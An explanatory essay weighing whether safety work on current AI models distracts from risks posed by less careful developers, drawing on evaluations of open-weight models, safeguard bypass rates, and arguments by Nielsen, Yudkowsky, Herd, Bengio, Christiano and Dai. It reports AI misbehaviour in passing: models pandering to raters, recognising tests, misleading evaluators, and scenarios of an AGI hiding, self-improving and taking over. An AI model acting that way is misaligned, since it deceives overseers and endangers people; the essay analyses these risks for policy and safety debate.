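# Does safeguarding today's AI systems distract from the risks of later systems built by less careful developers?

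## What the claim says and what it assumes

Companies that build advanced AI put part of their effort into making their own models safe. They train the models to follow instructions, refuse to help with weapons or hacking, and stay under their operators' control. Critics argue that this effort is misdirected. They say that the worst harm would come from later, stronger systems built by less careful developers, and that safeguards in one company's current model do little about other developers' future models.

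Suppose a careful company trains its model to refuse requests for help breaking into computer networks. Some months later, another developer releases an equally capable model without that safeguard. Anyone the first model refused can now use the second.

Events in 2026 came close to this. In February the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and in June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, and CAISI (2026) reported that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards let it help develop exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,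 it didn’t*. Z.ai had not neglected safety altogether, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of a similar sequence. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which it says was the first model that could produce sophisticated exploits entirely on its own, and restricted access to trusted defenders. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment of those safeguards deserves some caution. Restricting Mythos Preview did not stop the ability from spreading, but in the meantime the defenders found more than 10,000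 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Both GLM models are *open-weight*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives users access through an interface it controls. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the frontier on the institute's hacking tests has consistently consisted of closed models.

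### What safety work on current models consists of

Most safeguarding work falls under *alignment*, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Better alignment lowers the risk of accidents, where a system does something nobody wanted, and of misuse, where a user wants something the developer does not, such as help with a biological weapon. A model that obeys its users can still be dangerous. OpenAI first trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and a tester reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however heinous. It began refusing such requests only after another round of training.

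Developers usually use human feedback to train a model to do what they mean. People rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rated well. In a variant that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, written principles replace some of the human ratings. Ratings are a flawed guide to good behaviour, though. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on them sometimes pander to the user.

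*Misuse safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping a user do serious harm. They include trained refusals, filters that scan requests and answers, and checks on accounts with suspicious activity. Attackers keep finding phrasings that get past these safeguards, and developers keep retraining models to resist them. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

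Before release, developers test models for dangerous abilities to learn which protections each model needs. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations and might reveal deception that isn't apparent from its answers. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that these methods were not yet known to work as well as other ways of evaluating a model. Once a model is in use, operators can read its written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, confine it to a closed computing environment (a "sandbox"), or require a person to approve its actions. These measures mainly guard against accidents.

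Much of this protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own servers. Refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. However, other developers can learn how to make a model safe and use that knowledge themselves.

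### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that this work distracts from later dangers has five premises:

1. The worst harm would come from systems stronger than today's.
2. Less careful developers will build some of those systems.
3. Safety work on current systems does little about the ones that less careful developers build.
4. That work uses up money, people or attention that could help, or it speeds the danger up.
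5. Other work would help more.

*Which Future?* (2026), by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, is the fullest recent statement of the claim. It concerns *superintelligence*, a system that could rapidly learn to far outperform an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most writers on the subject fear that such a system would escape control. Nielsen takes that threat seriously but treats it as a special case of a broader danger, which even a perfectly obedient system could pose. He fears that superintelligence would speed up science so much that someone finds "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity and that nobody can easily defend against.

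A less careful developer is any company, state or group that builds or releases strong AI with markedly less effort to prevent serious harm than the most careful developers make. Such developers need not be malicious. Nielsen expects military organisations to build models without guardrails, and expects many companies to have reasons to do the same that seem compelling to them. His example is gene therapy, whose developers need viruses that infect human cells and would have little use for a model that knows nothing about such viruses. Someone could also steal the weights of a closed model and strip out its safeguards, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

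Nielsen uses Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute, to show how little a safeguard may achieve outside its own model. The institute trained Evo 2 without viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the resulting model performs very badly when someone asks it for a human virus. But the institute also released the weights and the training code. Anyone with the missing sequences can train the model further, and the institute acknowledges in its paper that this may defeat the safeguard. Nielsen compares safe AI models to safe matches. Societies control fire through building codes, better materials and alarms rather than guardrails on matches. In the United States, these measures cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014.

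This premise can fail in two ways. Less careful developers might adopt careful developers' methods because the methods are cheap or because customers want them. Or they might adopt none, but careful developers might use their own strong, trustworthy systems to keep the dangerous ones in check, which is the hope behind Holden Karnofsky's distinction between cautious and incautious actors. The Evo 2 example shows only that a user can undo one safeguard in one model, so it doesn't bear on either possibility.

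Even if the first three premises are true, safeguarding today's systems is a distraction only if it also hinders other work or makes the danger itself more likely. Seat belts, for example, are not a distraction from bridge safety just because they do nothing to stop bridges from collapsing.

### Three meanings of "distracts"

People who say that present safety work distracts may mean that it *fails to carry over*, protecting users of today's models without reducing the larger danger from later ones. This reading assumes that stronger systems will come, that less careful developers will build them, and that current work has little effect on what those developers build. It requires no assumption about budgets. An engineer could accept this claim and still improve her company's filters, because fraud and hacking with today's models are worth preventing.

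They may instead mean that it *crowds out* better work. A researcher who trains models to refuse harmful requests is not designing ways to verify a treaty, and a minister who hears that the leading models are safe may not ask about the others. This version of the claim assumes that money, people or attention are limited and that there is a better use for them. It does not assume that safety work is useless against later systems. A foundation could believe that alignment research will spread to every developer and still expect a larger return from funding the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

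Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what customers want, so public money for that kind of alignment work may only replace private money. This is an argument for spending public funds on work that mainly reduces risk, much of which still concerns current models. It is not a reason to think that companies would spend the savings on anything better if public money replaced theirs.

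Or they may mean that the work *backfires*. Nielsen argues that much alignment research is "market-supplied safety", his term for safety that companies provide because it is profitable. Training on human feedback made chatbots do what customers want and made them more acceptable to governments and the press. He thinks this speeds up the spread of AI and, with it, the discovery of dangerous technologies. Guest and colleagues add that alignment work may advance AI's abilities faster than its safeguards, or give people a false sense of security. It may also make a system safe enough to be worth selling but not safe enough for society, or more obedient to an owner who means harm.

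If safeguarding today's systems does net harm, there is a case for stopping it even if nobody has a better use for the money and even if the methods carry over to later systems built by other developers. The danger from a malicious developer grows if the methods carry over, because a method that makes any developer's model obey its developer will work for a malicious one too. Someone who argues both that the work backfires in this way and that it fails to carry over therefore has to say which methods carry over and which do not.

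One can also accept that the work can backfire without opposing it. Guest and colleagues describe all four mechanisms and still expect that, with precautions, public support for alignment work would be highly beneficial. The precautions they propose include independent audits, tight security around model weights and limits on open release of the most powerful models.

The opposite complaint is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy. This dispute bears on what expert reviews cover. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Both complaints assume that one concern displaces another, an effect that researchers have looked for in experiments, but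 they disagree about which concern deserves more attention. Safety work on current models can be criticized from both sides, since people worried about the future may call it too short-sighted and people worried about injustice may call it too technical. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who object that most technical methods for balancing different people's preferences in AI may distract from problems of social power and concentrated wealth.

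### Which premises evidence can test

Testers can measure how quickly less careful developers are catching up and how careful they are now. To measure the lag, they can give an open-weight model the same tasks as older closed models and count the months between equal scores, as AISI does. To measure care, they can count refusals. These measurements support the premise that less careful developers will build strong systems, but only by extrapolation. A gap of a few months in 2026 could widen if computing power becomes decisive, or close if leading developers release their own weights.

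Experiments can test much of the premise that safety work fails to carry over. Researchers can check whether a method that works on one model also works on a stronger one, or retrain a protected model and see which protections survive. They can also check rival companies' published records to see whether those companies have adopted a method. The hope that careful developers could hold dangerous systems in check is much harder to test ahead of time, because it depends on how attack and defence will compare when both use tools that do not yet exist.

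Budgets, job moves and surveys can provide evidence on whether crowding out occurs. Backfiring is harder to test, because the evidence would have to show that AI spread or advanced faster than it would have without alignment work, and nobody can observe how chatbots would have developed without that work.

The premise about where the worst harm lies is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. Forecasters can argue about how likely a catastrophe is, but they cannot measure how much a small chance of one should weigh against harm that is certain and happening now. Nielsen observes that people's intuitions about cheap, civilisation-ending technologies depend heavily on their professional background and seldom change after a few examples.

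The comparison with other work depends on what that work is. Some alternatives, such as software repair and the screening of DNA orders, already exist, so people can study their costs and results. Nielsen wants something far larger, a civilisation that keeps supplying enough safety for whatever it discovers, and concedes that nobody is close to a convincing programme for it.

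## The case that the least careful developer decides the outcome

Nielsen worries about what a superintelligence might discover. An older argument is about how many people will eventually be able to build one. If a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and more developers become able to build such a system every year, the most careful developer's precautions may do very little to prevent it.

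### Ever weaker builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people do. The necessary chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them, so groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can build a dangerous system. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He says that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

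He also thinks it is useless for the leader to build only a system too weak to be dangerous. He compares this to building a sponge, which is harmless but does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He chose Facebook because the people who ran its AI research openly disdained talk of AGI safety. The leader would have to use its system for a "pivotal act", a step large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this and mentions it only to show roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take. He is sure that no weak, safe system could perform one, because if stopping every other developer were that easy, people could do it now without waiting for AI.

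In Yudkowsky's account, the leading developer still has to align a system powerful enough to kill everyone, get it right on the first attempt, and finish before the others catch up. He dismisses work on making weak systems behave well because such systems would not stop the other developers from carrying on.

He gives no calculation behind "two years" or "six months". In June 2026, an export-control ban on Anthropic's most capable models provided a small test of what restricting one developer achieves. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence the same week, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed within days. An American rival was also close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack designed by AISI in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three,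 which is too few attempts to rank them. Transformer calls the Chinese models comparable to Anthropic's, which is generous because CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, not with Mythos Preview. These are also hacking abilities, and a system that could destroy the world might take so much computing power that far fewer developers could build it.

### Obedient systems in many hands

Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail. Seth Herd, who works on alignment and is more hopeful, argued in 2024 that catastrophe would still be frighteningly likely even if alignment succeeded.

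Herd expects developers to make the first AGIs follow the orders of whoever runs them, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the combined values of humanity. Obedience is probably also easier to achieve than good values, because the operators of an obedient system can correct their mistakes as they find them.

Those operators then have to decide whether to stop everyone else from building an AGI, and Herd thinks they probably won't. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will not be able to melt the world's GPUs with tiny robots. It would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage their work and then watch the whole world for new projects. The attempt might fail, or it might start a nuclear war. Company executives may not dare to try. A government might, but its attempt would be more likely to end in war.

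So AGIs spread to more and more owners. Herd assumes that these systems are capable of *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that they can design better versions of themselves, which design better versions in turn. Sooner or later someone tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build hidden self-replicating factories, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and work there until it had a weapon that would succeed. Herd thinks whoever strikes first, with the fewest scruples, probably wins. The situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma that a growing number of players play only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, and nobody can punish a betrayal because there is no later round.

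No AI disobeys anyone in this story, so alignment that makes systems better at following orders would not prevent the disaster. Herd was unsure whether to keep helping with alignment work before settling what it would lead to.

The argument's weakest step is the one about owners who do nothing. Herd concedes that a handful of owners with similar values might act together to stop further projects, especially if political pressure came early. A coalition of AGIs might also monitor the whole world, perhaps using encryption to preserve some privacy. If enough people believed the prediction, they would work harder to keep it from coming true.

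### Knowing how is not enough

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, made a similar point in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) without assuming that every system obeys. He wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it would be unclear how to keep others from building dangerous ones. In his simplest scenario, the method for building a dangerous system becomes public, and one person who wants to kill on a huge scale uses it. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require enormous capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time.

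Careless developers would mostly have more ordinary motives. An army that wants AI agents for cyberwar, or a company competing hard for customers, may get better results by giving its systems more autonomy. Such a developer could know the safe method and still leave it out to get those results. Something similar has already happened with misuse safeguards. Developers have known for years how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, yet GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests.

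A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) separated the *control problem*, how to make a very capable AI do what its developers intend, from the *coordination problem*, how to get companies and governments everywhere to act safely. If everyone coordinated perfectly, they could refrain from experiments that might produce an uncontrollable system, so they would not strictly need to solve the control problem. But solving the control problem would not solve the coordination problem, since somebody could always decline to use the solution. Bengio wants a massive effort on both.

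### How open to attack the world is

Herd asked readers to find the flaw in the argument, and their main objection was that it holds only if attack is much easier than defence. One commenter accepted that this is true in biology but doubted that it is true in other fields. If defenders can usually absorb a first strike, the first owner to misuse an AGI does a lot of damage but then loses.

Another commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's claims that a pivotal act would be too hard for the first AGI and that whoever attacks first wins. If a first attack can defeat every rival for good, it is a pivotal act, and a well-meaning leader could have carried it out. If no attack can do that, a malicious owner can't win that way either. A reply in the thread accepted most of this but pointed out that an act can be possible and still be very difficult and bloody, so decent people would put it off, while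 the worst person with an AGI might not. This resolves the contradiction but changes the claim. The danger now comes from bad owners being more willing to attack than good ones, and political pressure or fear could reduce that difference.

On the balance between attack and defence, Herd replied that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop. An attacker might bomb the data centres that house rival AGIs and the people who control them, or use faked messages to provoke nuclear launches, and a superintelligence would think of better methods. These examples show how easily someone could start such a war, but not that the attacker would survive it. Herd admits that nuclear deterrence has held so far, but with only nine participants. A commenter answered that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. But deterrence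 depends on knowing whom to strike back at, and the attacker in Herd's story is in hiding.

The commenter's concession about biology matters because the argument requires attackers to have the advantage in only one field where an attack can kill most people. Bengio uses biology to answer the hope that many good AIs would defeat a few bad ones. An attacker can develop a pathogen secretly and release it all at once, while defenders struggle to find a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen may infect the side that released it, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that worry. By the same reasoning, learning to protect people against engineered pathogens would greatly weaken the argument, even if no careless developer changed its behaviour.

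*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington whose players, including well-known AI thinkers and former officials, responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers in the world. This took them months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it. The players largely agreed at the end that they had lost, which is evidence of how they expected such a conflict to go, not of how it would go. Steve Byrnes, whom Herd cites in support, has argued separately that good systems may fail to defend the world against bad ones.

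After the discussion, Herd added that none of the readers' suggestions seemed workable. In Herd's view, humanity could survive for a while if a few governments each controlled a superintelligence, but not indefinitely, unless those systems found ways to cooperate that no human has yet thought of.

### A calculation with five developers

As an illustration, suppose that five developers each build a system capable of causing a global catastrophe. One developer is careful, and its system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The other four systems have a 10 percent chance each, and the five risks are independent. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, so the total risk is 35.0 percent.

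If the careful developer makes its system perfectly safe, the total risk falls only to 34.4 percent. If the other four halve their risks, it falls to 19.4 percent, though changing four developers is presumably harder than changing one. But even if just one of the four halves its risk, the total falls to 31.4 percent, a reduction more than five times as large as the careful developer can achieve by perfecting its own system.

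The result changes if the careful developer is wrong about itself. Suppose its true risk is 30 percent.

| What changes | Total risk if the careful developer's risk is 1% | Total risk if it is really 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0% | 54.1% |
| The careful developer halves its risk | 34.7% | 44.2% |
| The careful developer becomes perfectly safe | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| The other four halve their risks | 19.4% | 43.0% |

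If the leading developer's risk is 30 percent, halving it does almost as much good as halving the risks of all the others. So the case against working on the leader's systems depends heavily on the leader already being safe. A reputation for care does not show that it is, because a developer can try harder than its rivals and still fail at a problem that nobody has solved.

The argument depends less on developers failing independently than it seems to. If all five developers relied on the same flawed method, they would tend to fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the four careless developers fail together and the careful one fails only when they do. The total risk is then 10 percent, and perfecting the careful developer's system would not reduce it.

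The total risk depends more on the assumption that all five developers can build an equally dangerous system. If only one of the four careless developers can, alongside the careful one, the total is 10.9 percent. If ten careless developers can, it is 65.5 percent, which is why Yudkowsky and Herd emphasize the spread of the technology so strongly.

The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's work has no effect on anyone else. If its published research lowered each of the other developers' risks from 10 to 9 percent, the total would fall to 32.1 percent, a reduction more than four times as large as the one from perfecting its own system. If its systems could stop half of the catastrophes that each of the others would cause, the total would be 19.4 percent, the same as if the others had halved their own risks. Helping other developers become slightly safer, or stopping a small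 share of the catastrophes they would cause, can therefore lower the total risk more than anything the careful developer does to make its own system safer.

### What its holders would do instead

Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build such systems. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. With estimates that high, it would hardly matter which company was more careful. If each of the five developers had a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe, halving the risk from four of them would leave the total above 99 percent, and with only one developer it would still be 90 percent. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky telling the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably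 better. He added that "none of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat them all alike.

This is a stronger position than the claim that the least careful developer decides the outcome. Someone who accepts that claim could still want the safest company to win the race, or want governments to build AGI together. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both options. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a joint project would still need a ban everywhere else to have time to work carefully. They also think it would fail, just as an international team of alchemists could not turn lead into gold. And they doubt that its managers would keep refusing to proceed. They write that the Chernobyl operators and the managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* both went ahead after three delays,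 though they admit they know less about institutions than about AI.

They propose a treaty instead. Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, as summarised by Askwho Casts AI under the same title, argues that shutting down one company or one country's data centres would not change the overall course. He wants a worldwide agreement to restrict the specialised hardware that trains and runs frontier systems, and he rejects violence as useless. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* urges governments to build an "off-switch" in advance, meaning the systems and infrastructure they would need to enforce a halt. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring and strict enforcement because some states might refuse to join.

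Herd would let a few governments go further, in the hope that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI will understand the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects, and share the benefits of their own AGI so that other countries accept the moratorium. They would use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible, and later to work out how to build a system with good values of its own. In a draft comment on US policy in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd suggested that the American government might work with China to slow the spread of AGI.

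Restricting who may build AGI concentrates power in the hands of those who still can. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones and loss of control to AI as separate catastrophic risks. Bengio had already warned against reducing one in ways that worsen the others. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral control, along with technology, not yet developed, for checking that states obey a treaty. Bengio also called for urgent spending on safety methods that would still work on much stronger systems. Sharing some of that research worldwide, such as general ways to evaluate dangers and build technical guardrails, would reduce all these risks.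 Other parts would make AI more capable, so sharing them would also help the least careful developers.

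## The case that safety work on today's models can raise the risk

If some safety research also makes AI more capable, even a careful company's research could do more harm than good. Several critics think much safety research does make AI more capable, though they disagree about how. Safety work may make AI easier to sell, or remove a company's reason to delay a release. It may also postpone the first serious accident until AI is powerful enough to make that accident far worse.

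### Safety that sells

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), written a year before *Which Future?*, focuses on the argument about sales. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a pandemic virus. An aligned system would refuse, but Nielsen thinks armed forces, many open-source groups and people who value truth above caution will want systems with fewer restrictions, and that such systems will always be easier to build. A developer who wants a model to understand nature has a fixed target, while making a model safe requires deciding which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and society's views on this keep changing.

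In this view, superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whether people or machines use it, and human control does not remove that power. Nielsen compares focusing on alignment to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics and trains only their arms. Stronger arms would help, but the swimmer would end up slower from neglecting all other training.

Alignment research also helps companies sell AI. Early chatbots often offended people, and Microsoft withdrew one called Tay in 2016 after users taught it racial slurs. Training on human feedback helped ChatGPT avoid such scandals, and its success drew enormous sums into a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects militaries, intelligence agencies and people with bad intentions to adapt the same techniques. They could do so, since OpenAI had used human feedback to make the early version of GPT-4 try to satisfy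 every request.

Nielsen accepts that markets often supply safety well. A plane crash harms an airline's own customers, and the public hears about it immediately. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. He expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be of this kind. A company whose model helps to design a drug will take credit for the drug, but it probably won't accept responsibility if someone uses its methods in another model to design a weapon.

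Hence his comparison with safe matches: a developer may briefly succeed with one product, but people can still start fires.

Nielsen suggests testing whether a line of work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governing AI and defending against new dangers. He thinks most alignment research fails this test. He also thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

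The test is hard to apply. Nielsen admits that people who build defences will increasingly rely on AI, which strengthens the companies that sell it. He tentatively counts open-source AI as a way of spreading power, although open-weight models are the easiest to strip of safeguards. Protecting a company's model weights from theft seems to fail the test because it helps the company keep its lead, but it also keeps strong models away from the people Nielsen fears.

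Another objection comes from Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's, who argues that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, everything depends on its goals, so alignment is the right aim. Nielsen replies that alignment is only part of making the world safe, and that the market will supply plenty of it. He suspects that alignment work has made a single dominant system less likely, but that if one does arrive, the work will have brought it sooner. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and gives no estimate of either effect.

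### How much alignment work speeds AI up

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had always expected the simple version to have problems with stronger systems, because people cannot reliably judge the consequences of everything such a system does. He hoped to move on to better methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Those methods also learn from expensive human judgments, so somebody had to get the simple version working first. A working version also lets researchers study real failures, such as models that learn to mislead the people rating them.

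Christiano doubts that his work sped AI up much. He thinks training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that he had sped up progress during those years by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thinks holding the technique back would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would have jumped when they noticed. He expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he values time gained years earlier less.

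A commenter named Oliver disagreed, arguing that human feedback was nearly the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from earlier models, and that ChatGPT had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. He and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they compared that sum with total investment, which Oliver put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building AGI. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his figures imply that the technique brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

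Both estimates are guesses, and the one apparent natural experiment was a poor one. In early 2023 Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot apparently trained without human feedback. It behaved so badly that Oliver called it economically unviable, and he took this as evidence that no other method would have made ChatGPT a success. But other commenters thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not.

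Another commenter argued that if other developers would have used human feedback anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. He also conceded that if training on human judgments cannot work for much stronger systems, most of the benefits he claims are not real.

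If the research was useful, it justified a delay of a few weeks, and Nielsen, who calls the defence "thoughtful but unconvincing", does not offer a larger estimate. Oliver's more serious worry was that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google, which he considered much less careful than the existing leaders, into the race. In the earlier example of five developers, adding a sixth with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe raises the total risk from 35.0 to 41.5 percent. That increase is about ten times the reduction that the careful developer can achieve by making its own system perfectly safe. However, it's hard to blame human feedback for Google's part in the race, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design all these chatbots use, and the company was already training large models.

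### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving a real safety problem can be harmful even if the solution works. Company leaders and officials can easily understand some problems, which Dai calls "legible", and are unlikely to allow a release until these are solved. They may not notice other problems, which are obscure or fall into a blind spot, so solving the legible ones can lead them to release a system that still has the others.

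Suppose a company will not release a powerful system until the system stops helping users make weapons, and expects to fix this by 2032. The system also has a subtler flaw that nobody in charge understands. If extra researchers fix the weapons problem by 2030, the company releases the system in 2030, and the few people studying the subtler flaw have two fewer years to solve it.

Dai concludes that work on the most visible problems has little or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai thinks it's better to work on hidden problems, and best to make them visible, which is almost as good as solving them because leaders would then have a reason to wait. But once a problem is visible, solving it may do harm if others are still hidden. Dai applies this even to MIRI, which Dai thinks focuses too much on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. If someone found a convincing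 way to align AI, MIRI's audience would see no further reason to hold back, although other dangers would remain.

At first Dai gave no examples of hidden problems, saying that most readers would misunderstand or dismiss them, but a list followed a few days later. One commenter suggested that a problem might stay hidden because it appears only in stronger systems, takes too long to explain, contradicts a common assumption about how AI works, or is politically inconvenient.

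Many commenters doubted that leaders would delay a release even for problems they could see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to force a release even if researchers had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still holds for any problems that do delay a release. This reply keeps the argument valid but limits its scope, because if few problems delay a release, little safety work can bring one forward.

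Some problems evidently do affect releases. Fear of misuse led several companies to add safeguards to new models in 2025 and Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities, with weak safeguards. Solving a visible problem therefore brings forward the releases of careful developers, who were waiting for a solution, much more than those of less careful developers. But their delay gains time to work on the hidden problems only if nobody else releases an equally dangerous system in the meantime. Dai's argument is thus weakest when less careful developers are close behind, which is the situation that worries people most.

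Dai admits that dividing problems into visible and hidden ones is a simplification. One commenter pointed out that trying to solve a problem leaders already half understand is probably a good way to make it clearer to them. Researchers may also have to solve a visible problem before they can tackle a hidden one. Dai reads Christiano's defence of human feedback this way, since aligning current models could teach researchers how to align systems that people cannot easily supervise. Dai would ask him whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

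Another commenter thought many safety researchers already follow a version of Dai's rule. In a 2023 talk, the researcher Buck Shlegeris said he looks for technical work that would improve a leading company's alignment plan when it is about to deploy an AI that could transform the world. The best preparation for important problems that will be obvious to the company by then is to have solutions ready, but if some will never become obvious, somebody has to start explaining them now. Dai and the researchers who work on current models seem to disagree mainly about which problems will become obvious, and nobody can check this in advance.

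### The climber who is bound to fall

Suppose a rock climber is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall sooner or later. With chalk she'll get higher first, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so you should not give it to her. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to say which assumption is wrong. There are three:

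1. The climber will certainly fall.
2. The higher she is when she falls, the worse the result.
3. With chalk, she will be higher when she first falls.

In the analogy, height stands for an AI system's power, and a fall stands for a safety failure, which the paper defines as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

They also give a probabilistic version, which relaxes the second and third assumptions. There may be pillows on the ground as well as spikes, so a high fall is not always worse than a low one. This version requires only that expected damage rises with the system's expected power at its first failure, and that safety measures raise that expected power. If you should not do what you expect to make things worse, then you should not add the safety measures. This version still assumes that a failure is certain. The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising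 surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that certainty. In this example, AI passes through four levels of capability, and a failure does damage of 10 at the first level, 100 at the second, 1,000 at the third and 10,000 at the fourth. Development stops at the first failure. If the chance of failure is 50 percent at each level, the expected damage is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.125 × 1,000 + 0.0625 × 10,000, or 780. The table compares this with the expected damage at lower chances of failure and under two other assumptions.

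| Chance of failure at each level | Development stops at the first failure | The same, but failure at the top level is certain | Development continues after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 780 | 1,405 | 5,555 |
| 20% | 1,170 | 5,266 | 2,222 |
| 5% | 479 | 8,624 | 556 |

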